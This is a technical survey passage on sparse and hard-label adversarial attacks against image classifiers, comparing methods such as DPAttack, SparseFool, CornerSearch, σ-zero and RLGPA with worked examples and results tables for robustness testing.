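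*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) connects these searches with the fast gradient sign method. Near a flat boundary, the sign direction that reaches the boundary in the shortest distance is the one along which the loss rises fastest, so its entries are the signs of the loss gradient. In the four-input example, these signs are (−, −, +, −), the direction that both RayS and ADBA found.

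Guessing the signs blindly is hopeless. The paper proves that, to find a direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least ζ with a failure probability of at most δ, it is enough to draw

−ln δ · e^(C d ζ²)

random sign vectors, where C is an unknown constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), a cosine of 0.1, an even chance of success and C = 1, this gives about 1.5 × 10¹³ vectors. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, which is only about 195.)

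That number is far larger than necessary. About one random direction in 70 million has such a cosine, so roughly 50 million draws give an even chance of finding one. For an ImageNet photograph, an even chance would require more than 10³⁰⁰ draws.

The paper presents this theorem as a guarantee for the version of RayS that flips single entries. But that version keeps every flip that helps rather than sampling blindly, so with a flat boundary it needs only about 3,072 checks on CIFAR-10.

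A second theorem covers the block version. Let s be the vector of gradient signs and v the final direction. Their dot product is d if all the signs agree and about 0 if half of them do. The theorem states that

s · v ≥ (‖gradient‖₁ / largest gradient entry) · (1 − total error)

where the error measures how far the blocks chosen at each stage fall short of the best ones. If the average gradient entry is a tenth the size of the largest and there is no error, the bound is 0.1d, which means that at least 55% of the signs are right. The theorem assumes small errors and does not prove them, so it shows what a good search depends on without guaranteeing one.

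Matching only some of the gradient's signs can be enough. The paper cites experiments with SignHunter, a similar method that uses scores, in which getting the signs right for the largest 20 to 30% of gradient entries gave success rates above 70%.

### A better start and better blocks

The paper's own method, DPAttack, replaces the all-ones start with a pattern built from the image's frequencies, which takes no queries. It divides the image into small squares, applies the discrete cosine transform to each, and measures how much each frequency varies from square to square. It then draws random noise with the same variances, converts it back to pixels and keeps only the signs.

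The idea is that networks are most sensitive at the frequencies where images vary most. On ViT-B-32 the correlation between sensitivity and variance was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. On ResNet-50 it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel the paper identifies as the most sensitive. The start still worked well on ResNet-50, with an average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's start and 0.363 for Gaussian noise.

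The pattern contains runs of consecutive entries with the same sign, which RayS's blocks would split. DPAttack treats each run as one unit and flips groups of whole runs. For an ImageNet photograph, this reduces 150,528 entries to about 6,000 to 20,000 units, depending on the size of the squares.

Flipping whole runs cannot correctly set the sign of every large gradient entry. The paper reports that, among the largest 2% of entries, stretches with the same sign are only one or two values long, while a run averages about 14 values with 11,000 units. A coarse search is still a sensible choice when queries are limited.

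The table shows the share of 200 images for which each method found a label-changing perturbation. The ℓ∞ limit on ResNet-50 was 0.05. DPAttack chose the size of its squares separately for each image.

| Network | Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| | 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| | 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| | 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
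| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 1,000 | 44.5% | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 20.5% | 20.0% | 21.0% |

On the standard network, DPAttack has a large lead at 50 queries, but by 5,000 queries all three methods succeed on every image. On the adversarially trained networks, it leads RayS by eight images on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, too few to establish a real difference.

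The frequency-based start also depends on flipping whole runs. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network with 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded for 45.0% of images from the all-ones start but only 28.5% from the frequency-based start. Flipping whole runs raised the success rate from the frequency-based start to 47.0%. On ViT, ADBA's search succeeded for 75.5% of images from either start, and flipping whole runs from the frequency-based start raised this to 85.5%.

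### Large perturbations by every other measure

A sign direction changes every input value except those that clipping holds at their limits. Its ℓ0 size is therefore close to the largest possible, even if changing one pixel would have been enough to change the label.

These perturbations also have a large ℓ2 length. Without clipping, it is √d times the ℓ∞ size, so a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.05 on an ImageNet photograph has an ℓ2 length of 19.4. The perturbations that Rony and colleagues found on another ImageNet network had an average ℓ2 length of 0.36.

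An image's minimum ℓ∞ distance only loosely limits its minimum ℓ2 distance, because a perturbation's ℓ2 length can be anywhere from its ℓ∞ size to √d times that size. If the minimum ℓ∞ distance of an ImageNet photograph is 0.05, its minimum ℓ2 distance can be anywhere from 0.05 to 19.4. On ResNet-50, two starting directions, ADBA's all-ones vector and Gaussian noise, reached the boundary at nearly the same ℓ∞ distance, but their average ℓ2 lengths were 114.9 and 49.4.

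## From 2018: minimising the number of changed pixels

RayS and ADBA change nearly every input value. A tester can instead look for a perturbation that changes the label by altering as few values as possible, however large each change is.

### Why scaling a direction cannot make it sparser

Scaling a direction doesn't change which of its entries are non-zero, so a line search can find how far to move along the direction but doesn't affect the ℓ0 size.

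Updating the direction θ as OPT and Sign-OPT do increases the number of changed values. Both methods add random Gaussian vectors to θ. These vectors have no zero entries, so a direction that changes only one value at first changes all of them after a single update. In the linear example, turning the ray from (0, −1) to (−0.005, −1) shortened the ray distance slightly but raised the number of changed inputs from one to two. The tester therefore has to search over sets of coordinates as well.

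For a single flat boundary, this search is easy. The tester calculates how much changing each coordinate within its allowed range could lower the margin, then changes the coordinates with the largest reductions until the margin reaches zero. For classifiers in general, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) note in *SparseFool* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of inputs grows.

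Finding the fewest inputs that change the label is NP-hard even for networks with one layer of ReLUs, because the set cover problem can be written in this form. Suppose a city must serve every district with as few fire stations as possible, and each possible site would serve certain districts. Give the network one input per site, which is 0 at x and can rise to 1, and one ReLU per district, which outputs 1 minus the sum of the inputs for the sites that serve it, or 0 if that is negative. Let the margin be the sum of the ReLU outputs minus 0.5. The label can change only if every ReLU output falls below 0.5, so every district needs at least one non-zero input. The smallest number of inputs that changes the label is therefore the smallest number of stations that serves every district. Particular cases can still be solvable, and FocusBranch established exact four-pixel minima for some MNIST images.

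The ℓ0 size of a perturbation also depends on whether a coordinate is a pixel or a single colour value. Croce and Hein count changed pixels, while Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, count changed colour values. A perturbation that changes only the red value of ten pixels has size 10 under both rules, but one that changes all three colour values of those pixels has size 10 under the first rule and 30 under the second. Percentages can differ even when the counts match. Changing ten red values alters 1% of a CIFAR-10 image's pixels but only 0.3% of its colour values.

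### SparseFool: one coordinate at a time

Modas and colleagues avoid the search over sets by minimising the ℓ1 norm. In the linear example, the shortest ℓ1 perturbation was (0, −2.5), which changes only the input with the largest weight. DeepFool can take ℓ1 steps, so it would seem to work as a sparse attack without modification.

ℓ1 DeepFool often fails when pixel values must stay within their allowed range. With x at (3, 2) and inputs between 0 and 5, lowering x₂ by 2.5 would make it negative. Clipping it to 0 leaves 2 of the margin of 10, so the label stays the same. A second ℓ1 step would choose x₂ again and make no progress. On VGG-16, an ImageNet network, ℓ1 DeepFool changed the label of almost every photograph by altering an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but after clipping it succeeded on only 13%. Clipping matters much less in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, where each pixel contributes little to the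 perturbation.

SparseFool handles the limits as it goes:

1. Run ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary, and compute the normal w there. Treat the boundary as a flat surface through that point.
2. Take the coordinate with the largest weight in w that the search has not yet used, and move it far enough to reach the surface.
3. If it hits its limit first, leave it there and go on to the coordinate with the next largest weight.
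4. On reaching the surface, check the network's label. If it has not changed, start again from the new point.

From (3, 2), the method lowers x₂ to 0 and then lowers x₁ by 0.67 to remove the remaining margin. The total change of 2.67 is the smallest possible in ℓ1. Because real boundaries curve, Modas and colleagues also let the method aim beyond the boundary, by a factor λ. A larger λ changes the label in fewer rounds but alters more pixels.

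The ℓ1 solution is not always the sparsest, even when the boundary is flat. If x is instead (3, 0.5) and the margin is 8, SparseFool first lowers x₂ to 0, which reduces the margin by 2, and then lowers x₁ by 2, for a total change of 2.5 across two inputs. Lowering x₁ alone by 2.67 also reaches the boundary, with a slightly larger total change but only one changed input.

On MNIST, SparseFool changed a median of 1.66% of the pixels, about 13, and took 0.14 seconds per image. JSMA, an earlier method that uses gradients to rank pixels by influence, changed 4.85% and took 0.66 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SparseFool changed about 13 pixels in 0.69 seconds. On the same network, Modas and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search, with more and more pixels until it succeeded. It needed only about 2 pixels but took 167 seconds, so SparseFool's main advantage was speed. On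 four ImageNet networks, SparseFool succeeded on every image, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels in 5 to 10 seconds. Setting the same number of randomly chosen values to black or white fooled those networks at most 18.2% of the time.

### CornerSearch and PGD₀

Croce and Hein search over sets of pixels directly, using the network's scores. Their CornerSearch first tries every pixel on its own, setting it to each of the eight extreme colours in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. This takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. For each competing class, it then ranks these one-pixel changes by how far they move the scores towards that class.

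If no single change is enough, the search combines them. It draws two changes at random from the top 100, favouring the top of the list so strongly that the first is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last. It tests 1,000 pairs for each class, then moves on to sets of three pixels, four and so on up to 50. Random draws give the search a chance to find changes that work well together, since changes interact in a network. If the boundary were flat, their effects would add up, and the top of the list would always be the best choice.

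Croce and Hein tested the method on a Network in Network model, using 1,000 images from each collection. Pointwise is a label-only attack explained later in this section.

| Attack | Access | MNIST success | MNIST median pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | gradients | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | gradients | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
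| SparseFool | gradients | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Pointwise | labels | 92.4% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | scores | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

The two attacks that don't use gradients found the sparsest perturbations, whereas in ℓ2 gradient-based attacks usually find the smallest ones. This is probably because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, while a sparse attack makes large changes to a few pixels. The gradient-free attacks also needed more computation. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels and SparseFool 101, but SparseFool was about 55 times faster.

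Croce and Hein also adapted PGD to ℓ0 as a faster alternative, suitable for adversarial training. After each gradient step, their PGD₀ keeps the k pixels whose changes matter most to the projection and restores the rest. Like PGD, it is a fixed-budget attack. On CIFAR-10 with at most ten changed pixels, CornerSearch cut the accuracy of an ordinary network to 2.2%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 10.8% after training on ℓ∞ perturbations, 13.8% after training on ℓ2 perturbations, and 46.0% after training with PGD₀.

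Relying on a single sparse attack can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. On one of their MNIST networks, which was ℓ∞-trained, accuracy with at most 15 changed pixels was 96.0% under SparseFool, 60.0% under PGD₀, 1.6% under Pointwise and 0% under CornerSearch. The two weaker attacks, SparseFool and PGD₀, both follow gradients, so gradient masking is a likely cause. Modas and colleagues had used only SparseFool to judge an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network. The median share of pixels changed rose from 1.27% to 2.44%. They call this a slight change, although the median nearly doubled, and some of the rise may also come from a weaker search.

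### σ-zero: a smooth stand-in for the count

The ℓ0 count gives an optimiser nothing to follow, since it jumps by 1 as soon as a value changes and then stays flat. Cinà and colleagues replace it with

sum over i of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.03 as 0.47, and a change of 0.001 as 0.001. The slope is greatest for changes of about 0.018, where it is more than a thousand times the slope at 0.5. The optimiser therefore pushes small changes towards zero and leaves large ones almost alone, which is appropriate for minimising a count.

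The attack divides this sum by the number of input values, adds a loss, and minimises the total. The loss is the score margin plus 1 while the label is correct, and zero once it is wrong. Since the divided sum never exceeds 1, the total for any perturbation that changes the label is no higher than for any that doesn't, so the method needs no constant c to balance the two terms.

On its own, the smooth sum tends to leave tiny changes in every input value, and each of those counts fully towards the true ℓ0 size. Cinà and colleagues therefore add a threshold τ. Every iteration has four parts:

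1. Compute the gradient and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step against it and clip the values to the valid range.
3. Restore every value whose change is smaller than τ.
4. Raise τ slightly if the label is now wrong, and lower it slightly if the label is still correct.

The step length starts at 1, the full range of a pixel, and τ starts at 0.3. The first step therefore keeps changes only where the gradient is at least 30% of its largest entry. The step length and the adjustments to τ then shrink over 1,000 iterations, and the attack returns the sparsest label-changing perturbation it has found. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for every network.

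The table gives the median number of changed input values, with seconds per image in brackets. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were adversarially trained. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the boundary towards x.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 463 (2.9) | 3,072 (11.3) | not run | not run |
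| FMN | 24 (0.2) | 26 (0.6) | 12 (0.7) | 58 (4.3) |
| Brendel–Bethge | 89 (0.7) | 16 (4.7) | 7 (232) | 31 (178) |
| σ-zero | 9 (0.3) | 11 (0.7) | 5 (1.2) | 23 (5.7) |

σ-zero changed the label of every image in these tests and was nearly as fast as FMN. Its median on ResNet-18 was five values out of 150,528.

SparseFool's median of 3,072 means it changed every value in the image. This cannot be its normal behaviour, since its designers and Croce and Hein both found medians of 11 to 13 pixels on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Cinà and colleagues ran it with default settings on much more robust networks, and either the settings or the networks could explain the higher median.

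The medians also depend partly on each network's accuracy. Cinà and colleagues define the distance by the true label, so a test image that the network already misclassifies has a distance of zero, and they include these zeros in the median. This could help explain why one adversarially trained ImageNet network had a median of only 3, below that of the ordinary ResNet-18.

Fixed-budget attacks came closer to σ-zero. In 2022, *Sparse-RS* reported that a random search using the network's scores had outperformed attacks with full access to the network. Cinà and colleagues gave Sparse-RS 2,000 queries and a budget of 100 changed values. It succeeded on 89.3% of ImageNet photographs for ResNet-18, compared with 99.7% for σ-zero. For the robust network in the table, the rates were 45.9% for Sparse-RS and 78.8% for σ-zero. σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 such comparisons.

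### Restoring values when only labels are available

The Pointwise attack, by Lukas Schott and colleagues, needs only the classifier's labels. It starts from an image that already has a different label and greedily restores the original values one at a time, keeping each restoration if the label still differs from the original image's label.

The number of values left changed can depend on the order in which the attack tries to restore them. For example, the four-input classifier with weights (3, 4, −1, 2), now with a margin of 3.5, has a margin of −6.5 at the starting perturbation (−1, −1, +1, −1). If the attack restores the second value first, the margin rises to −2.5. Restoring the first value would then bring back the original label, so the attack leaves it changed. It can restore the third value but not the fourth. The search ends with two changed values, neither of which it can restore,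 although changing the second value alone would have been enough.

The other weakness is the number of queries, since testing each value once takes 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) instead uses an evolutionary search called SparseEvo. Each candidate is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that specifies which values keep their changes and which return to the original. The search produces new masks from earlier ones and favours those that change the image less without losing the new label. A single query can therefore test restoring many scattered values at once.

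Vo and colleagues tested SparseEvo on convolutional networks and vision transformers. *SegPAR* (2026) applied label-only sparse search to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of the whole image, and describes itself as the first systematic study of that setting.

Pointwise and SparseEvo only choose which parts of the starting image to keep and don't look for new values. A poor starting image can therefore leave the result far above the minimum, even if the search finds the best possible mask.

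### LSDAT: a line search along a sparse direction

A line search can still be useful if the direction is sparse from the start. In *LSDAT*, Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues (2021) get such a direction by splitting images into a low-rank part and a sparse part. A few repeated row patterns can describe the low-rank part, which holds most of the background. The sparse part is zero at most pixels and holds edges and details.

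Esmaeili and colleagues extract the sparse part of the original image and of an image with another label, then subtract the first from the second to get the direction θ. To meet an ℓ0 limit, they keep only the largest entries of θ. They then move along θ in fixed steps and query the label after each one. The distance moved does not affect the ℓ0 size, so they take large steps and use the saved queries to try other starting images, up to 100 for each photograph. A second version first tries starting images that worked before.

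On ResNet-50, with changes to 1% of the coordinates, this second version succeeded on 64.0% of images with an average of 12.2 queries. GeoDA, a label-only method that estimates the boundary's normal, succeeded on 47.0% with 500 queries. At 0.5%, the success rates were 51.2% and 30.0%. LSDAT's averages cover only successful attacks, though, and an image on which all 100 starting images fail takes at least 100 queries.

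Esmaeili and colleagues argue that their direction is probably the sparse direction closest to the shortest path to the boundary. They assume that the original and starting images lie close together near an almost flat boundary, but acknowledge that this may not hold. It is unlikely to hold for two random photographs of different things. LSDAT finds a sparse perturbation efficiently, but its distances are loose upper bounds on the minimum.

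### RLGPA: learning how to restore

Early in a restoring search, most changes are unnecessary and the tester can remove them in large groups. Near the end, almost every group contains a necessary change. In *RLGPA*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to choose how to proceed at each stage. The reward is based mainly on how many values each decision restores.

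The network chooses among three ways to group and order the changed values:

- Primary sorts the values by the size of their change and tests the smallest first.
- Safe forms random groups and tests those with the largest average change first.
- Memory first tests the values that have most often belonged to successful restorations of the same image. A value that has failed three times and never succeeded scores 1/5, while an untested one scores 1/2.

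RLGPA also chooses a group size of 0.4%, 0.2% or 0.1% of the values that are still changed, although only seven of the nine combinations are available. After each decision, it makes at most 32 queries, then forms new groups from the remaining changes. It keeps a restoration only if it passes a label query, so the number of changed values never rises.

The table shows the median share of colour values changed at the full query limit, which is in brackets and applies only to the label-only attacks. Zhou and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet-18 and 200 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50 for each type of search.

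| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted (500) | CIFAR-10, targeted (2,000) | ImageNet, untargeted (5,000) | ImageNet, targeted (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.59% | 22.36% | 0.16% | 65.64% |
| SparseEvo | 2.15% | 1.81% | 0.23% | 0.70% |
| RLGPA | 0.26% | 0.85% | 0.04% | 0.34% |
| PGD₀, with gradients | 0.68% | 1.56% | 0.05% | 0.37% |
| σ-zero, with gradients | 0.13% | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

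RLGPA found the sparsest perturbations of the label-only methods, about 8 colour values for untargeted changes on CIFAR-10. SparseEvo did much better in the targeted CIFAR-10 search with half the queries, at 2.10% compared with 8.69%. Its untargeted result on CIFAR-10 looks poor by comparison. The untargeted median was larger than the targeted one, even though any targeted perturbation also counts as an untargeted one, and it did not improve between 200 and 500 queries.

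Zhou and colleagues call RLGPA's sparsity comparable to that of the gradient-based attacks. That is fair for PGD₀, but σ-zero changed about half as many values as RLGPA on CIFAR-10 and a quarter as many on ImageNet. The same comparison weakens an earlier claim by Vo and colleagues that SparseEvo was competitive with the best gradient-based attacks on ImageNet.

The planner does learn, since training it on 40 CIFAR-10 images lowered the median number of changed values on 20 other images from 165 to 23. But learning may not be necessary. On a set of 100 images, the trained planner reached a median of 24.5, and a fixed rule that always used Memory with the middle group size reached 25.5, a difference well within chance. Forming new groups after each decision mattered far more, since keeping the original groups raised the median to 128. The choice of group size also had no significant effect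 on these images, as expected, because all three settings round to groups of one once 250 or fewer values remain changed.

A planner that keeps learning has another drawback for measuring robustness. It applies what it learned on earlier images to later ones, so an image's measured distance depends on when it is tested. Zhou and colleagues also tested a planner that they trained on 120 images and then froze. Its median was 26.0, so freezing the planner avoids the problem with little loss in performance.

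### Conspicuous pixels

Most of these attacks push pixels to extremes, so even a few changes can be obvious. Croce and Hein show a photograph in which changing 0.04% of the pixels alters the label, but the changed pixels are visible as specks of the wrong colour. If a perturbation is meant to go unnoticed, a small ℓ0 distance can be poor evidence of how robust the classifier is.

One reply is that visibility does not always matter. Croce and Hein treat the ℓ0 distance as a test of a classifier's robustness to failed pixels or dirt on a windscreen, and Modas and colleagues mention raindrops on a stop sign. The measure suits failed pixels well, but it suits dirt and raindrops less well because they cover connected patches, whereas the attacks can change pixels anywhere in the image.

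The other reply is to restrict the changes. SparseFool can keep every value within a fixed distance of the original, which jointly limits the number and size of changes. Croce and Hein object that even a small change stands out against a clear sky, so they set a separate limit for each pixel. They compute the standard deviation of colour across the pixel's two horizontal neighbours and across its two vertical ones, and take the square root of the smaller. For a grey-scale image, the pixel may change by at most κ times this amount. If the smaller deviation is 0.09 and κ is 0.8, the limit is 0.24. The limit is zero in a uniform area and along a clean horizontal or vertical edge, where a stray pixel would be easy to spot. In colour images, the rule scales a pixel's colours up or down together, which mostly changes its brightness and not its hue.

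The restriction makes it much harder to change the label. For the photograph with visible specks, an alteration that Croce and Hein consider imperceptible changed 2.7% of the pixels, almost 70 times as many as the visible one. Unrestricted CornerSearch had reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 2.2% accuracy with ten pixels. The restricted version, allowed 100 pixels, reduced it only to 52.4%. A restricted version of PGD₀ reduced it to 27.6%, but always changed all 100 pixels, while CornerSearch mostly changed only a few.

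## From 2018: limiting how a perturbation is spread over the input

Researchers usually look for small perturbations because they expect the altered image to look like the original. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a perturbation with a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

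### What people see at a given norm

A perturbation with a large norm can leave a photograph looking almost the same. A slight rotation or shift, for example, changes almost every number in the image. Sharif and colleagues give two CIFAR-10 examples, a dog and a horse, that a network mislabels after such a movement. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.8 and the largest change to any value was at least 0.87, so a search for the smallest perturbation would never return these images.

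The team ran three online studies to show that a small norm is also insufficient. The 399 participants each sorted 25 images into ten classes. One group saw the original images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well. For ℓ0, a member of the team edited digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the team guided an attack with SSIM, a formula that scores the structural similarity of two images. The table shows how often participants chose the correct class.

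| Norm and images | Size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result matters most for measuring robustness. If changing 35 pixels makes nearly everyone read a 3 as an 8, a classifier should also change its label, and it would be a fault if the classifier needed a larger perturbation to do so.

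However, the sizes in the table are much larger than most of the minimum distances in earlier sections. Sparse attacks on MNIST changed a median of about 7 to 13 pixels. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, FMN found a median ℓ2 distance of 0.61 and RayS a mean ℓ∞ distance of about 0.04. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against large fixed limits than against the shortest perturbations. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits, and they do not claim that published adversarial examples were visible.

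Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a related problem without any attack. In his example, under each of the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, some images of different digits are closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. With the digit 1 excluded, the closest pair of MNIST images from different classes in ℓ1 was a 7 and a 9, which were 19.9 apart.

### Effective support

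The perturbations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an ℓ1 norm of 4, but the first puts all the change on one input and the second divides it equally among four. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measure this difference with

effective support = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

For (4, 0, 0, 0) this is 16/16 = 1, and for (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 16/4 = 4. When all the changed values change by the same amount, the effective support is the number of changed values. Otherwise it is lower, because small changes add little to it. The perturbation (3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) changes four values, but its effective support is only 1.17.

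Like the ℓ0 count, effective support is the same all the way along a ray, but it varies smoothly as the direction turns.

### SAIF: separate limits on place and size

*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) uses separate variables to control where an image changes and by how much. A mask s has one entry between 0 and 1 for each colour value, and its entries sum to at most k. A second vector p holds the sizes of the changes, each at most ε. The perturbation is the product of s and p, entry by entry, and the attack looks for the s and p that raise the classifier's loss the most.

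It uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which at each step finds the permitted point furthest in the direction given by the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. For p, this point has +ε or −ε in every entry. For s, it has ones in up to k of the most useful places and zeros elsewhere. Any point between two permitted points is also permitted, so the algorithm never needs a projection.

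Limiting the sum of the mask does not strictly limit the number of changed values. Suppose k = 1 and the mask starts at (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). If the second input is the most useful, a step halfway towards (0, 1, 0, 0) gives (0.125, 0.625, 0.125, 0.125). The sum is still 1 and the mask's effective support has dropped from 4 to 2.3, but all four entries remain non-zero. Imtiaz and colleagues use the sum because the number of non-zero entries is much harder to optimise.

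In a test on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, untargeted attacks could change 1,000 of the 268,203 colour values, each by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. The sparse attack SAIF succeeded on 89.0% of images, compared with 40.5% for GreedyFool and 38.9% for SparseFool, two other sparse attacks. The gap was much smaller on ResNet-50 with 3,000 values, where SAIF succeeded on every image and GreedyFool on 97.2%.

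Some of the competing attacks probably performed below their best. With up to 200 changed values on Inception-v3, SparseFool succeeded on 48.9% of images when each value could change by at most 100 levels, but on only 32.1% when the limit was 255. Every perturbation that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so a good search would succeed at least as often under the looser limit.

SAIF's reported success rate on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high. It succeeded on 91.2% of images when allowed to change a single colour value, while CornerSearch needed a median of two whole pixels. The two teams tested different networks, but I would still want to check that SAIF changed only one value per image, rather than several values whose mask entries summed to no more than one.

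### Norms with p between 1 and 2

A tester can also change how the perturbation is spread over the inputs by choosing a norm between ℓ1 and ℓ2. In the linear example with weights (3, 4), the shortest ℓ2 perturbation changes the two inputs in the ratio 3 to 4, and the shortest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the second. For p between 1 and 2, each input's change is proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/(p − 1), so the ratio is 9 to 16 at p = 1.5 and 81 to 256 at p = 1.25. As p falls towards 1, the perturbation concentrates on the input with the largest weight.

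In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine architectures and four image datasets. To compare attacks of equal strength, they set each perturbation limit so that the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal value.

They used two measures of sparsity, in the broad sense of how unequal the changes are. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0.75 for (4, 0, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1). The Hoyer measure is 1 and 0 for the same two perturbations. For a given number of inputs, it is effective support on another scale, because the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ in its formula is the square root of effective support.

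The Gini index, Hoyer measure and effective support don't depend on where the changes are. They are the same for the perturbations (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 2, 0), although the first is smoother. Replacing each entry with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours changes the entries of the first by a total of 1.33 and those of the second by 4.67. Duhme and colleagues based two smoothness measures on how much smoothing changes a perturbation, one using Gaussian blur and the other removing high frequencies. A third measures how closely each pixel matches a straight-line prediction from its neighbours.

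Smoothness generally rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4, while sparsity fell most steeply between p = 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise was usually a p between 1.3 and 1.5. The best p was around 1.3 for convolutional networks, and higher and more variable for most transformers. For the transformer Swin-T v2, it rose from 1.3 to 1.7 after adversarial training.

This range depends heavily on how the team defined a compromise. They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p with the highest minimum score, so a measure that barely varied with p counted as much as one that varied greatly. Their smoothness formulas also give a better score to a smaller perturbation of the same shape, so part of the apparent gain in smoothness may be due to a difference in size.

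The results near p = 1 are even less certain, because the team used a version of PGD at exactly 1 and a Frank–Wolfe method above it. They report a peak in sparsity at about p = 1.3 and attribute it mainly to the difference between these algorithms, but they contradict themselves about which algorithm gives sparser results. The study is good evidence that p affects how a perturbation is spread over the input, but it does not establish that ℓ1 perturbations are inherently less sparse than those at 1.3.

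### A cap on every colour value

Shirian and colleagues asked how much an ℓ1 attack depends on making a few large changes. They kept its total budget B and added a cap c on the change to any one colour value. The permitted perturbations satisfy

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, and x + δ is a valid image

With B = 4 on CIFAR-10, an attack could use the whole budget by changing four colour values from 0 to 1. If each value can change by at most 16/255, the attack must change at least 64 values to use the same budget.

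After each step, the attack moves its proposed perturbation v to the nearest permitted one. This projection subtracts a number λ from the size of every entry, sets entries whose size is below λ to zero, and then applies the cap and the limits of the image. A larger λ never increases the total size, so bisection can find the λ that brings the total down to B. If the cap and image limits alone bring the total within B, λ is zero.

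Suppose v = (5, 2, 1, 0), B = 4 and c = 2, with no other limits. At λ = 0 the result is (2, 2, 1, 0), whose total of 5 is too large. At λ = 2.5 it is (2, 0, 0, 0), whose total of 2 is too small. Bisection converges to λ = 0.5, which gives (2, 1.5, 0.5, 0), with a total of 4.

Shirian and colleagues added this projection to three attacks. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, SLIDE follows only the largest gradient entries, and FMN is the minimum-norm attack from an earlier section. They tested each attack on two networks per dataset for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which made 18 settings with standard models. For each setting, they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and chose the smallest that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. The next table shows seven of these settings, with B = 4 on CIFAR-10 and B = 20 on ImageNet.

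| Network | Attack | Chosen cap | Success, uncapped | Success, capped | Fall in median peak | Rise in median effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% | 146% |
| | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 56% | 46% |
| | FMN | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.3% | 73% | 187% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% | 743% |
| | SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.3% | 83.4% | 80% | 96% |
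| | FMN | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 84% | 240% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | APGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% | 649% |

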